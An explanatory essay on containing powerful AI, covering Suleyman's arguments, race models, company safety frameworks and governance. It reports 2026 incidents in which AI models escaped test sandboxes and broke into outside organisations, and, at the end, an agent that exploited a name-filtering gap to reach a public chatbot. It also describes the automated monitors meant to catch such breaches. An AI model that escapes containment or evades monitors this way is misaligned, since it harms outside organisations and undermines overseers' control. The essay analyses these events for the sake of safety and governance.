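# Containing powerful AI systems: restraint, cooperation, verification, enforcement and the judgement of decision-makers

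## What containment covers beyond technical safeguards

Containment, applied to artificial intelligence (AI), means keeping powerful AI systems within limits that people can set, check and enforce. Engineers do part of this work by isolating a system, monitoring it and building ways to shut it off. But people must decide to install those safeguards, pay for them, configure them properly and leave them on. These people work in competing companies under competing governments, so the subject includes company policy, law, treaties and inspection as well as engineering. It drew wide public attention in 2026, when AI models under test at several large companies broke into the computers of outside organisations.

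A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called model weights, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model, measured in operations or in specialised chips. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers usually run risky evaluations in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be closed off from other systems.

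### A sealed box or a set of guardrails

In the narrow sense, containing an AI system means isolating it. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026) covers an open letter whose signatories use the word this way. They want developers to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet.

The best-known broad definition of containment comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, defines it as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. Rowe (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, reproduces the passage for the book's publisher. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an extract from *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman prefers to think of containment as guardrails at many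 levels, strong enough in theory to stop a runaway catastrophe. He sees the appeal of "a kind of magic box" that seals a technology away, but thinks it suits only extreme cases, such as rogue malware or a dangerous pathogen.

In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) describes guardrails that consist of regulation and better technical safety, along with new forms of ownership and governance, a different culture inside technology companies, and international treaties. He compares the effort to the Cold War policy of the American diplomat George Kennan, who wanted to hold the Soviet Union within its borders through a combination of military, economic and cultural pressure. But the balance of power Suleyman has in mind is between people and their tools.

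Sealing a machine does not stop a manager from deciding to connect it, or a rival firm from training a similar model and never sealing it.

### Why Suleyman expects technologies to spread

Suleyman begins his case for the broad sense with history, arguing in *Containment for AI* that every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s, Gutenberg's in Mainz, and around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after he invented the first practical automobile in 1885; a little over a century later, the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Boston's *The Coming Wave*, a summary of the book, attributes this kind of growth to a loop in which demand leads people to make cheaper and sturdier versions, which raise demand again. As a technology spreads, its inventors lose their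 say in how it is used. Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music.

Deliberate attempts to hold a technology back have a poor record. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a wiki page that paraphrases Suleyman's book, lists efforts that failed in the long run, including those against the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a weaving device), and general resistance to foreign technology in Tokugawa Japan and in China under the Qianlong emperor. Suleyman considers nuclear weapons only a partial exception. Arsenals are well below their 1980s peak and nobody has used the weapons in war since 1945, but thousands of warheads remain deployed, new states keep trying to build them, and there have been many accidents and close calls. The ban on CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged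 the ozone layer, was more successful, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed.

This argument from history is weaker than it sounds. Technologies are called "foundational" only if they spread, so a survey of foundational technologies will always find that they spread. In *AI's Wave*, a review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs add that professional historians would find its central metaphor of waves simplistic. Suleyman's questions for judging how hard a technology is to contain are more useful. Most of the answers suggest that AI is hard to contain. It has almost any number of purposes, whereas a nuclear weapon has one. It is software, so it can be copied and changed quickly; its costs are falling; it can act with little human supervision; and it promises military and economic advantage to whoever leads. But advanced chips depend on specialised machines, materials and knowledge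 that very few organisations have, and he expects that to help containment in the near term.

He also doesn't think law alone can contain the technology. Regulation does not stop accidents or determined criminals, and it does not compensate developers for the money they would forgo. Above all, governments want to own the technology as well as restrain it, and regulation leaves them with the same reasons to get ahead of each other.

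### Ten steps, and who would have to take them

The last chapter of *The Coming Wave* proposes ten steps, grouped below by who has to act, with the book's numbering in brackets.

| Who must act | What they would do |
|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | Expand technical safety work on the scale of the Apollo programme (1); turn critics into makers, who build the controls in from the start (4); share failures openly so that others learn from them (8) |
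| Companies | Adopt ownership and governance that tie profit to a wider purpose (5) |
| Companies and governments together | Audit systems, so that outsiders can see whether safety measures work (2) |
| Governments | Use choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips, to buy time (3); build technology themselves, set standards and regulate (6); conclude treaties that limit the most dangerous capabilities (7) |
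| The public | Form movements that demand control and hold the others to account (9) |
| Everyone | Make the separate measures reinforce each other (10) |

Only the first step is entirely engineering. Audits are partly technical, but they also need a company that grants access and an outside party with the authority to inspect.

Mitcham and Fuchs find the programme naive in places. They object to the Apollo comparison, citing the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The first was hard, but everyone could tell what success would look like. They think an international AI safety programme is the second kind of problem, even if it is funded. They also complain that the "we" who must act keeps changing, from the authors to AI researchers to the West to all of humanity. Suleyman anticipated this. He writes that no functional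 "we" exists and that people should therefore build one, which is the purpose of step nine. His answer is candid, but it leaves nobody responsible for the programme at the start, when the incentives to ignore it are strongest.

In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out that Suleyman was urging the world to buy time while Inflection, his company at the time, prepared a training run that might be 10 to 100 times larger than the one behind GPT-4. Suleyman replied that the run was not dangerous at that scale, that the main threat came from powerful models spreading into many hands, and that his staying out would not make such models any less likely. He also valued taking part when governments drew up commitments. His argument about staying out may well be true of any one company, but every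 company can make it, and a containment programme needs some way of answering it.

In that interview Suleyman said that AI pursuing its own agenda would become a problem in about eight to twelve years. He also said that an obsession with superintelligence (AI far beyond human performance) had distracted from the real debate, and that many people in policy circles had dismissed such talk as speculative. His emphasis had changed by November 2025, when he asked in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) how anyone can contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. He writes that every laboratory, start-up and government will have to do so "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and that people who mean harm are a further problem. He adds that nobody he has met has a reassuring account of how to do this.

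Taken literally, the demand is almost impossible to meet, because a lapse by anyone at any time would violate it. Suleyman himself proposes lowering the demand by building less dangerous systems. He favours systems that are specialised by field, such as medicine, with real restrictions on their autonomy, and expects these to be easier to contain. Competitors may not settle for them, and he concedes that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

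### Why safety research cannot stand in for restraint

Suleyman's list covers who should act but gives little detail on how the parts depend on each other. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a simple model that is better for that in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He names three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step is. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back or redirect development when safety requires it.

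In the model, each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which is the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation helps the developer estimate it, and restraint keeps the frontier from passing it. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers can find the slime with a flashlight and melt it with a heat lamp, but they must also be able to stand still until it has melted.

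Safety progress therefore cannot replace restraint. Research raises S, but it takes time and does not by itself slow C. If C rises faster than S, it will overtake S however good the research is, unless somebody holds C back. Handing the research to AI systems speeds it up, but how much time those systems get still matters, as Carlsmith argues in a later essay on restraint. (He works at Anthropic, a frontier developer, but writes for himself.) Restraint would be unnecessary only if S stayed ahead of C without it. That could happen if making advanced AI safe proves easy, but a developer cannot count on it beforehand.

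Restraint and technical safety work depend on each other. A halt during which nobody does safety research doesn't advance technical safety, and Carlsmith disagrees with campaigners who would give up technical work to push for restraint alone. Delay also does harm, since people go on dying of causes that a safe and very capable AI might prevent, and civilisation stays exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation at 0.1%. He roughly estimates that even if safe superintelligence removed both, another year of waiting would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He assumes in this estimate that the world can start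 and stop a slowdown cleanly, which is the part he doubts most.

### The test incidents of 2026

Carlsmith says his model leaves out some complications, including that a developer who can build something safely may still do it unsafely. In 2026, several developers did so while testing their own models.

OpenAI's incident was the most serious. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), the company acknowledged in July that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it had not yet released, had left a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability at the time. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before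 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

At Anthropic, the fault lay in the arrangement between the company and a testing partner, whose test environment had stayed connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies as a result. In one case, the effects reached 15 outside systems. InfoCom reports that two of the affected companies learned of the intrusion from Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and the earliest faulty evaluation to April, so the oldest error may have gone unreported for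 about three months.

Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had broken into an outside company after a similar error in the test set-up. According to Karadeglija, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test of its cybersecurity capabilities. If these accounts don't count any victim twice, models from four developers broke into eight organisations.

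Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, attributes the incidents entirely to bad engineering. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents did exactly what their makers had asked, in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. He calls the incidents "totally preventable" and says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher made a similar complaint about the laboratories the same week, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

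LeCun's diagnosis fits the Anthropic cases closely, and the scientists behind the October letter accept much of it. They write that the incidents can be viewed as irresponsible lapses in standard security practice, which sturdier procedures would have prevented (AFP report in Boursorama's *IA*, 2026). They disagree with LeCun about what to expect next, saying that such incidents will recur and do more damage unless developers change how they work. They want better sandboxes and research on making the models themselves more predictable.

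The scientists have the stronger argument about recurrence. Disconnecting a test machine from the internet is a simple and long-known safeguard, so ignorance cannot explain why several of the world's best-funded technology companies failed to do it within a few months of each other. It required one person to check a setting and another to confirm the check. Two facts limit what the cluster shows. The other disclosures followed OpenAI's, so some may have come about because companies had begun to look. The failures were also rare, at about one in 47,000 runs if each of Anthropic's three cases was a single run. But developers run so many evaluations that even a low rate per run produces intrusions.

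The delays in finding these failures are harder to blame on sandbox design. A better sandbox might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. Finding such a failure quickly depends on who reads the logs and whom they have to tell. Anthropic found its failure by searching through old runs.

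## Why competing developers find restraint costly

A developer that slows down to make its models safer bears the losses alone, while its rivals share the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Suleyman uses the same logic to defend his own training run, arguing that staying out would not make powerful models any less likely. Game-theoretic models help to show when this logic holds.

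### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s and the highest score wins, so any increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

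A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en); if that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Safety falls when there are more teams, when enmity is higher, and when μ is lower, meaning that skill matters less compared with cutting corners.

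What the teams know also matters. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these disaster risks for μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities raises the risk because it lets teams judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team has little to lose from cutting corners if it knows it is weak, or if it is in the lead but can see a rival close behind.

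Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in this version of the model, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. These percentages depend on simplifying assumptions, above all that each team chooses only once, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

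### Two developers and three kinds of game

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows the role of enmity more clearly. Two developers each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. Each values winning at 100 and a disaster at 0. The risk of disaster is 5% if both restrain themselves, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. A lone racer wins 90% of the time. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win.

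The result depends on how much a developer values a safe win by its rival. If it values such a win at 40, racing against a restrained rival gives 0.8 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40) = 75.2, while restraint gives 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 66.5. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Value of a rival's win | If the rival restrains | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
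| 40 | Restrain 66.5, race 75.2 | Restrain 36.8, race 49 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 70 | Restrain 80.75, race 77.6 | Restrain 58.4, race 59.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 80 | Restrain 85.5, race 78.4 | Restrain 65.6, race 63 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

At 40, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get 49 points each, although each would get 66.5 if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each gains by breaking the promise. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty larger than the 8.7 points a developer gains by racing while the other holds back.

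At 70 they are in an assurance game, where each prefers restraint if it expects the other to show it. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one results depends on what each developer believes about the other. Evidence that the rival is holding back can be enough to produce restraint without any penalty. It needn't be very strong, since restraint is the better choice for a developer that sees more than about a 26% chance of the rival restraining itself. At 80, each developer prefers restraint even without such evidence.

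Developers face an assurance game only when their enmity is between about 62 and 73, so a modest change in how they regard each other can move them into a different game. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

Carlsmith thinks people assume a prisoner's dilemma too readily. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its competitor to rush has a strong reason to rush too. If it expects the competitor to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and a better position afterwards may not justify that. He warns that pessimism about competitors can be self-fulfilling in such a game.

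Public remarks by the heads of AI companies don't settle whether their firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this to suggest that each firm wants to slow down only if its rivals do. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer that everyone paused. The remarks don't show whether a developer would still hold back if its rivals had already paused and it could race undetected.

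In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent argued against a pause because "the Chinese won't pause" and because nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The first reason is a belief about a rival, which better evidence could change. The second implies that a Chinese win would have almost no value for the United States, in which case racing is the better choice whatever China does.

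*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to accelerate development or cooperate. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In the model, countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they perceive. When the perceived risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

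### More than two developers

More competitors usually make restraint harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As more firms compete, they shift resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They do so because, as Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

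Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing. Each developer counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, and speed also wins it customers at its rivals' expense. In his model, a developer accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough hazard (the accumulated risk of catastrophe). If a common rule binds everyone, "enough" is simply the monthly discount rate r, which he sets at 0.25%. For N competing developers it is

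Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers this comes to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the figure under a common rule.

Gan examines competition between developers in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this analysis, with three competing developers and no common rule, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the three follow a common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Without a rule, the chance is 53% for two developers and 81% for four.

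These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by another group and chose κ so that three developers would race at a speed he had already assumed. His finding that competition for the prize accounts for most of the extra pressure to race therefore partly follows from these choices. The effect of extra developers also depends on how he counts the danger. If each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down as others join, although total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

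The two models differ on what one cautious developer can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect its rivals to slow down too if its commitment is credible. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint slows rivals if the prize is large enough compared with what each developer keeps anyway, and speeds them up if the prize is smaller. His main scenario is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals. A large one slows them somewhat, but achieves much less than a common rule. Having more developers also makes it more likely that one will underestimate the danger and go ahead alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

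### Rivals who can respond to each other

Real developers make decisions repeatedly and can react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh study two such firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). The firms continually adjust their development speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a share of the top development speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

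Their results resemble the three cases above. They summarise the danger of racing as a single disaster rate. If that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint fails and both firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these two cutoffs, either outcome is possible. So firms restrain themselves more easily when the danger is greater. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth, which lowers both cutoffs.

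In the middle range, the threat of a permanent race can hold both firms to a slow pace. Each stays at the speed of safety research as long as the other does, and both race for good after any breach. The threat works only if firms notice a breach in time, but companies' internal models can be ahead of the ones they release. If a rival sees only released models, a cheater can build up a lead before the rival reacts. Where the disaster rate never rises above the upper cutoff, there is a longest detection delay at which the threat still works.

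This seems to contradict the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they can use information to decide when to gamble, but not to respond to their rivals. Developers who release one model after another are closer to the repeated game, which makes openness about internal models more valuable than *Racing to the Precipice* suggests. However, in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, a firm that can quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait and stop second. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop at first, and support one again only once it is good enough. With very little trust, both firms race until disaster.

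Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond more to their rivals than to the risk itself. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

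Participants played unsafe about as often at 60% as at 90%, contrary to the researchers' preregistered hypothesis. Their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. But they were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and tended to do it more when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main hypotheses had failed, and the evidence on falling behind is weaker, with statistically significant results in only one of two full analyses. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, as in the earlier race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when a disaster would affect everyone.

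### Investors and disagreement about risk

The models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh do not include investors as players, but investors can affect quantities in those models. Shareholders who want quick returns raise a company's discount rate, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a higher rate favours racing when the danger grows with a firm's lead over safety. A company may then race even if its managers would rather wait. By contrast, an investor with equal stakes in both firms in the two-developer example would value either firm's win at 100 and want both to hold back.

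Disagreement about the risk can do more damage than impatience. In the most favourable case in the example, a rival's win is worth 80. Suppose one developer in that case believes that the risk of disaster is 5% whatever anyone does. By its own estimate, if its rival is restrained, racing is worth 93.1 and restraint 85.5. If its rival races, racing is worth 85.5 and restraint 77.9. It will race in both cases, and it sees no benefit in an agreement because it values mutual restraint and mutual racing equally, at 85.5.

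Carlsmith points out that such a party fits neither the assurance game nor the prisoner's dilemma, since it would not want everyone to slow down. Abraham and colleagues leave the problem out by assuming that both countries perceive the same risks. Assurance that rivals will slow down cannot persuade such a developer to do the same, but penalties might, as might test results that change its mind about the danger.

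### Whether careful developers must stay at the frontier

Some people accept that racing is dangerous and conclude that the most careful developer should try to win. They argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for a responsible company to lead, because a leader has time to spend on safety. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) sets out a strong form of this argument, in which a monopoly held by a responsible developer is better than breakneck competition because the monopoly gives society time to understand and regulate the technology.

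In the Armstrong model, when every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. A longer lead therefore makes the outcome safer. But the formula doesn't include the leader's intentions, so even a conscientious team with a tiny lead cuts nearly all its precautions. Carlsmith calls slowing down while ahead "burning a lead", and notes that it gains only as much time as the lead is long. That may not be much if everyone else is racing too, even if they are all racing to get far enough ahead to slow down.

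A careful developer also intensifies the race by joining it. In the two-developer example, the risk is 20% when one developer races and 30% when both do. If the careful developer joins, it might win half the time, with its careless rival's wins carrying a 30% risk. Its own wins would then have to carry a risk below 10% for the total to be lower than the 20% risk if it had stayed out. It would have to keep its risk below a third of its rival's while developing at the same speed. The intrusions of 2026 came from models made by four developers, including Anthropic, which gives little reason to expect so large a gap in safety.

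*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that joins the race because its rivals won't stop may make them less likely to stop.

The argument for staying ahead is strongest when rivals will race whatever happens and the careful developer slows down once it leads. Outsiders have trouble checking whether it will slow down, because every company can promise to be careful later. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but move them for fear of losing their competitive advantage. He gives no evidence for this motive. A developer that wants others to believe its promise could say in advance how much of its lead it would give up and what finding would make it do so.

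## Restraint inside a single company

Developers that say in advance what would make them hold back usually do so in a safety framework. This is a published policy that ties named levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds, to safeguards the company promises to have in place. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first such policy that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies have published twelve such policies.

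A framework restrains a company only if people inside it test the model and judge the result honestly. Someone must also have the power to stop the work, and their superiors must not overrule that decision.

### One model's path through a framework

OpenAI's model Astra went through most of these stages in August and September 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

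OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which places a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

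OpenAI announced on 7 August that, after preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It then paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write attacks for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In an assessment led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

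On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. In the same announcement it declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI deserves some credit for tightening security on a suspicion, without waiting for proof. But it also wrote the threshold, picked the tests, and judged both the danger and its own remedy. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and that leadership is also responsible for revenue and release dates.

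It is unclear how much testing capacity supports the advice. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

The more serious weakness is in what the thresholds measure. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July had never received a Critical designation, since Astra was the first to get one and had no part in the attack. So the framework's special duties for models still in development did not apply to the attacking models. OpenAI accepted in August that it needed an approach that goes beyond the framework. Its other policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to match Californian and European law, has a similar gap, because its risk processes apply to externally deployed models but to internal ones only in some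 cases.

### Who can overrule a safety decision

The three best-known developers give the last word to different people.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the tests and safeguards | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal review councils |
| Who oversees them | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | A board whose majority the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects | Alphabet's management and board |
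| Who can outvote the overseers | The rest of the Foundation's board | The founders together with employees | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold most of Alphabet's votes |

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints those directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the Foundation's safety committee could halt a release. Formal powers like this can be weaker in practice. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days.

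Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead, then informed the board and the trust.

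But the seven founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most questions put to stockholders. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body in general, but not one for AI safety. The trust gains power later. If the group that holds the special share has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears.

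Google DeepMind has no comparable outside body. It belongs entirely to Alphabet, an ordinary company. Under DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils review the plans for a model that approaches a threshold. A DeepMind executive who wants to stop a release has to persuade colleagues and superiors at Google.

None of these structures guarantees caution. They determine who prevails once someone starts a dispute about safety, and at Anthropic and Google the founders would win if it came to a vote.

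### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic built the new version around published safety plans, which it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports.

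The familiar argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone loses ground without preventing the dangerous model from being built. Anthropic took the same position with investors in November. On thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but thinks slowing down only helps if the whole industry does it. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors.

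Critics saw the new policy as a retreat. The newsletter Transformer titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026), and thezvi complains that the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The exception is large. A company in a close race has no significant lead and is most tempted to cut corners, so Anthropic has limited the promise to the situation where it is easiest to keep. The industry-wide condition in the prospectus is more useful, because a rival in an assurance game needs to hear that others will slow down if it does.

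However, the old pledge held only as long as the people who could rewrite it chose to keep it, and they rewrote it when it became burdensome. An outsider who relied on it in 2025 would have been wrong within months.

### The halts of 2026

Even without the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its work. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By then, its models had broken into three companies during faulty tests. Anthropic's other training continued during the pause.

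OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes broader halts, prompted by the Hugging Face attack and the early signs about Astra. Right after discovering the attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each workload and let some resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

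OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing it monitors, and it reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these measures.

The new rules also changed who can stop a run. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This design is sensible because the teams pause when they are unsure, without having to convince an executive first.

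A real case tested it about a month later. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web for information about a person. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the agent found a gap in the filtering of the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. The agent sent the chatbot a trial question about France, then 18 requests for help with its task.

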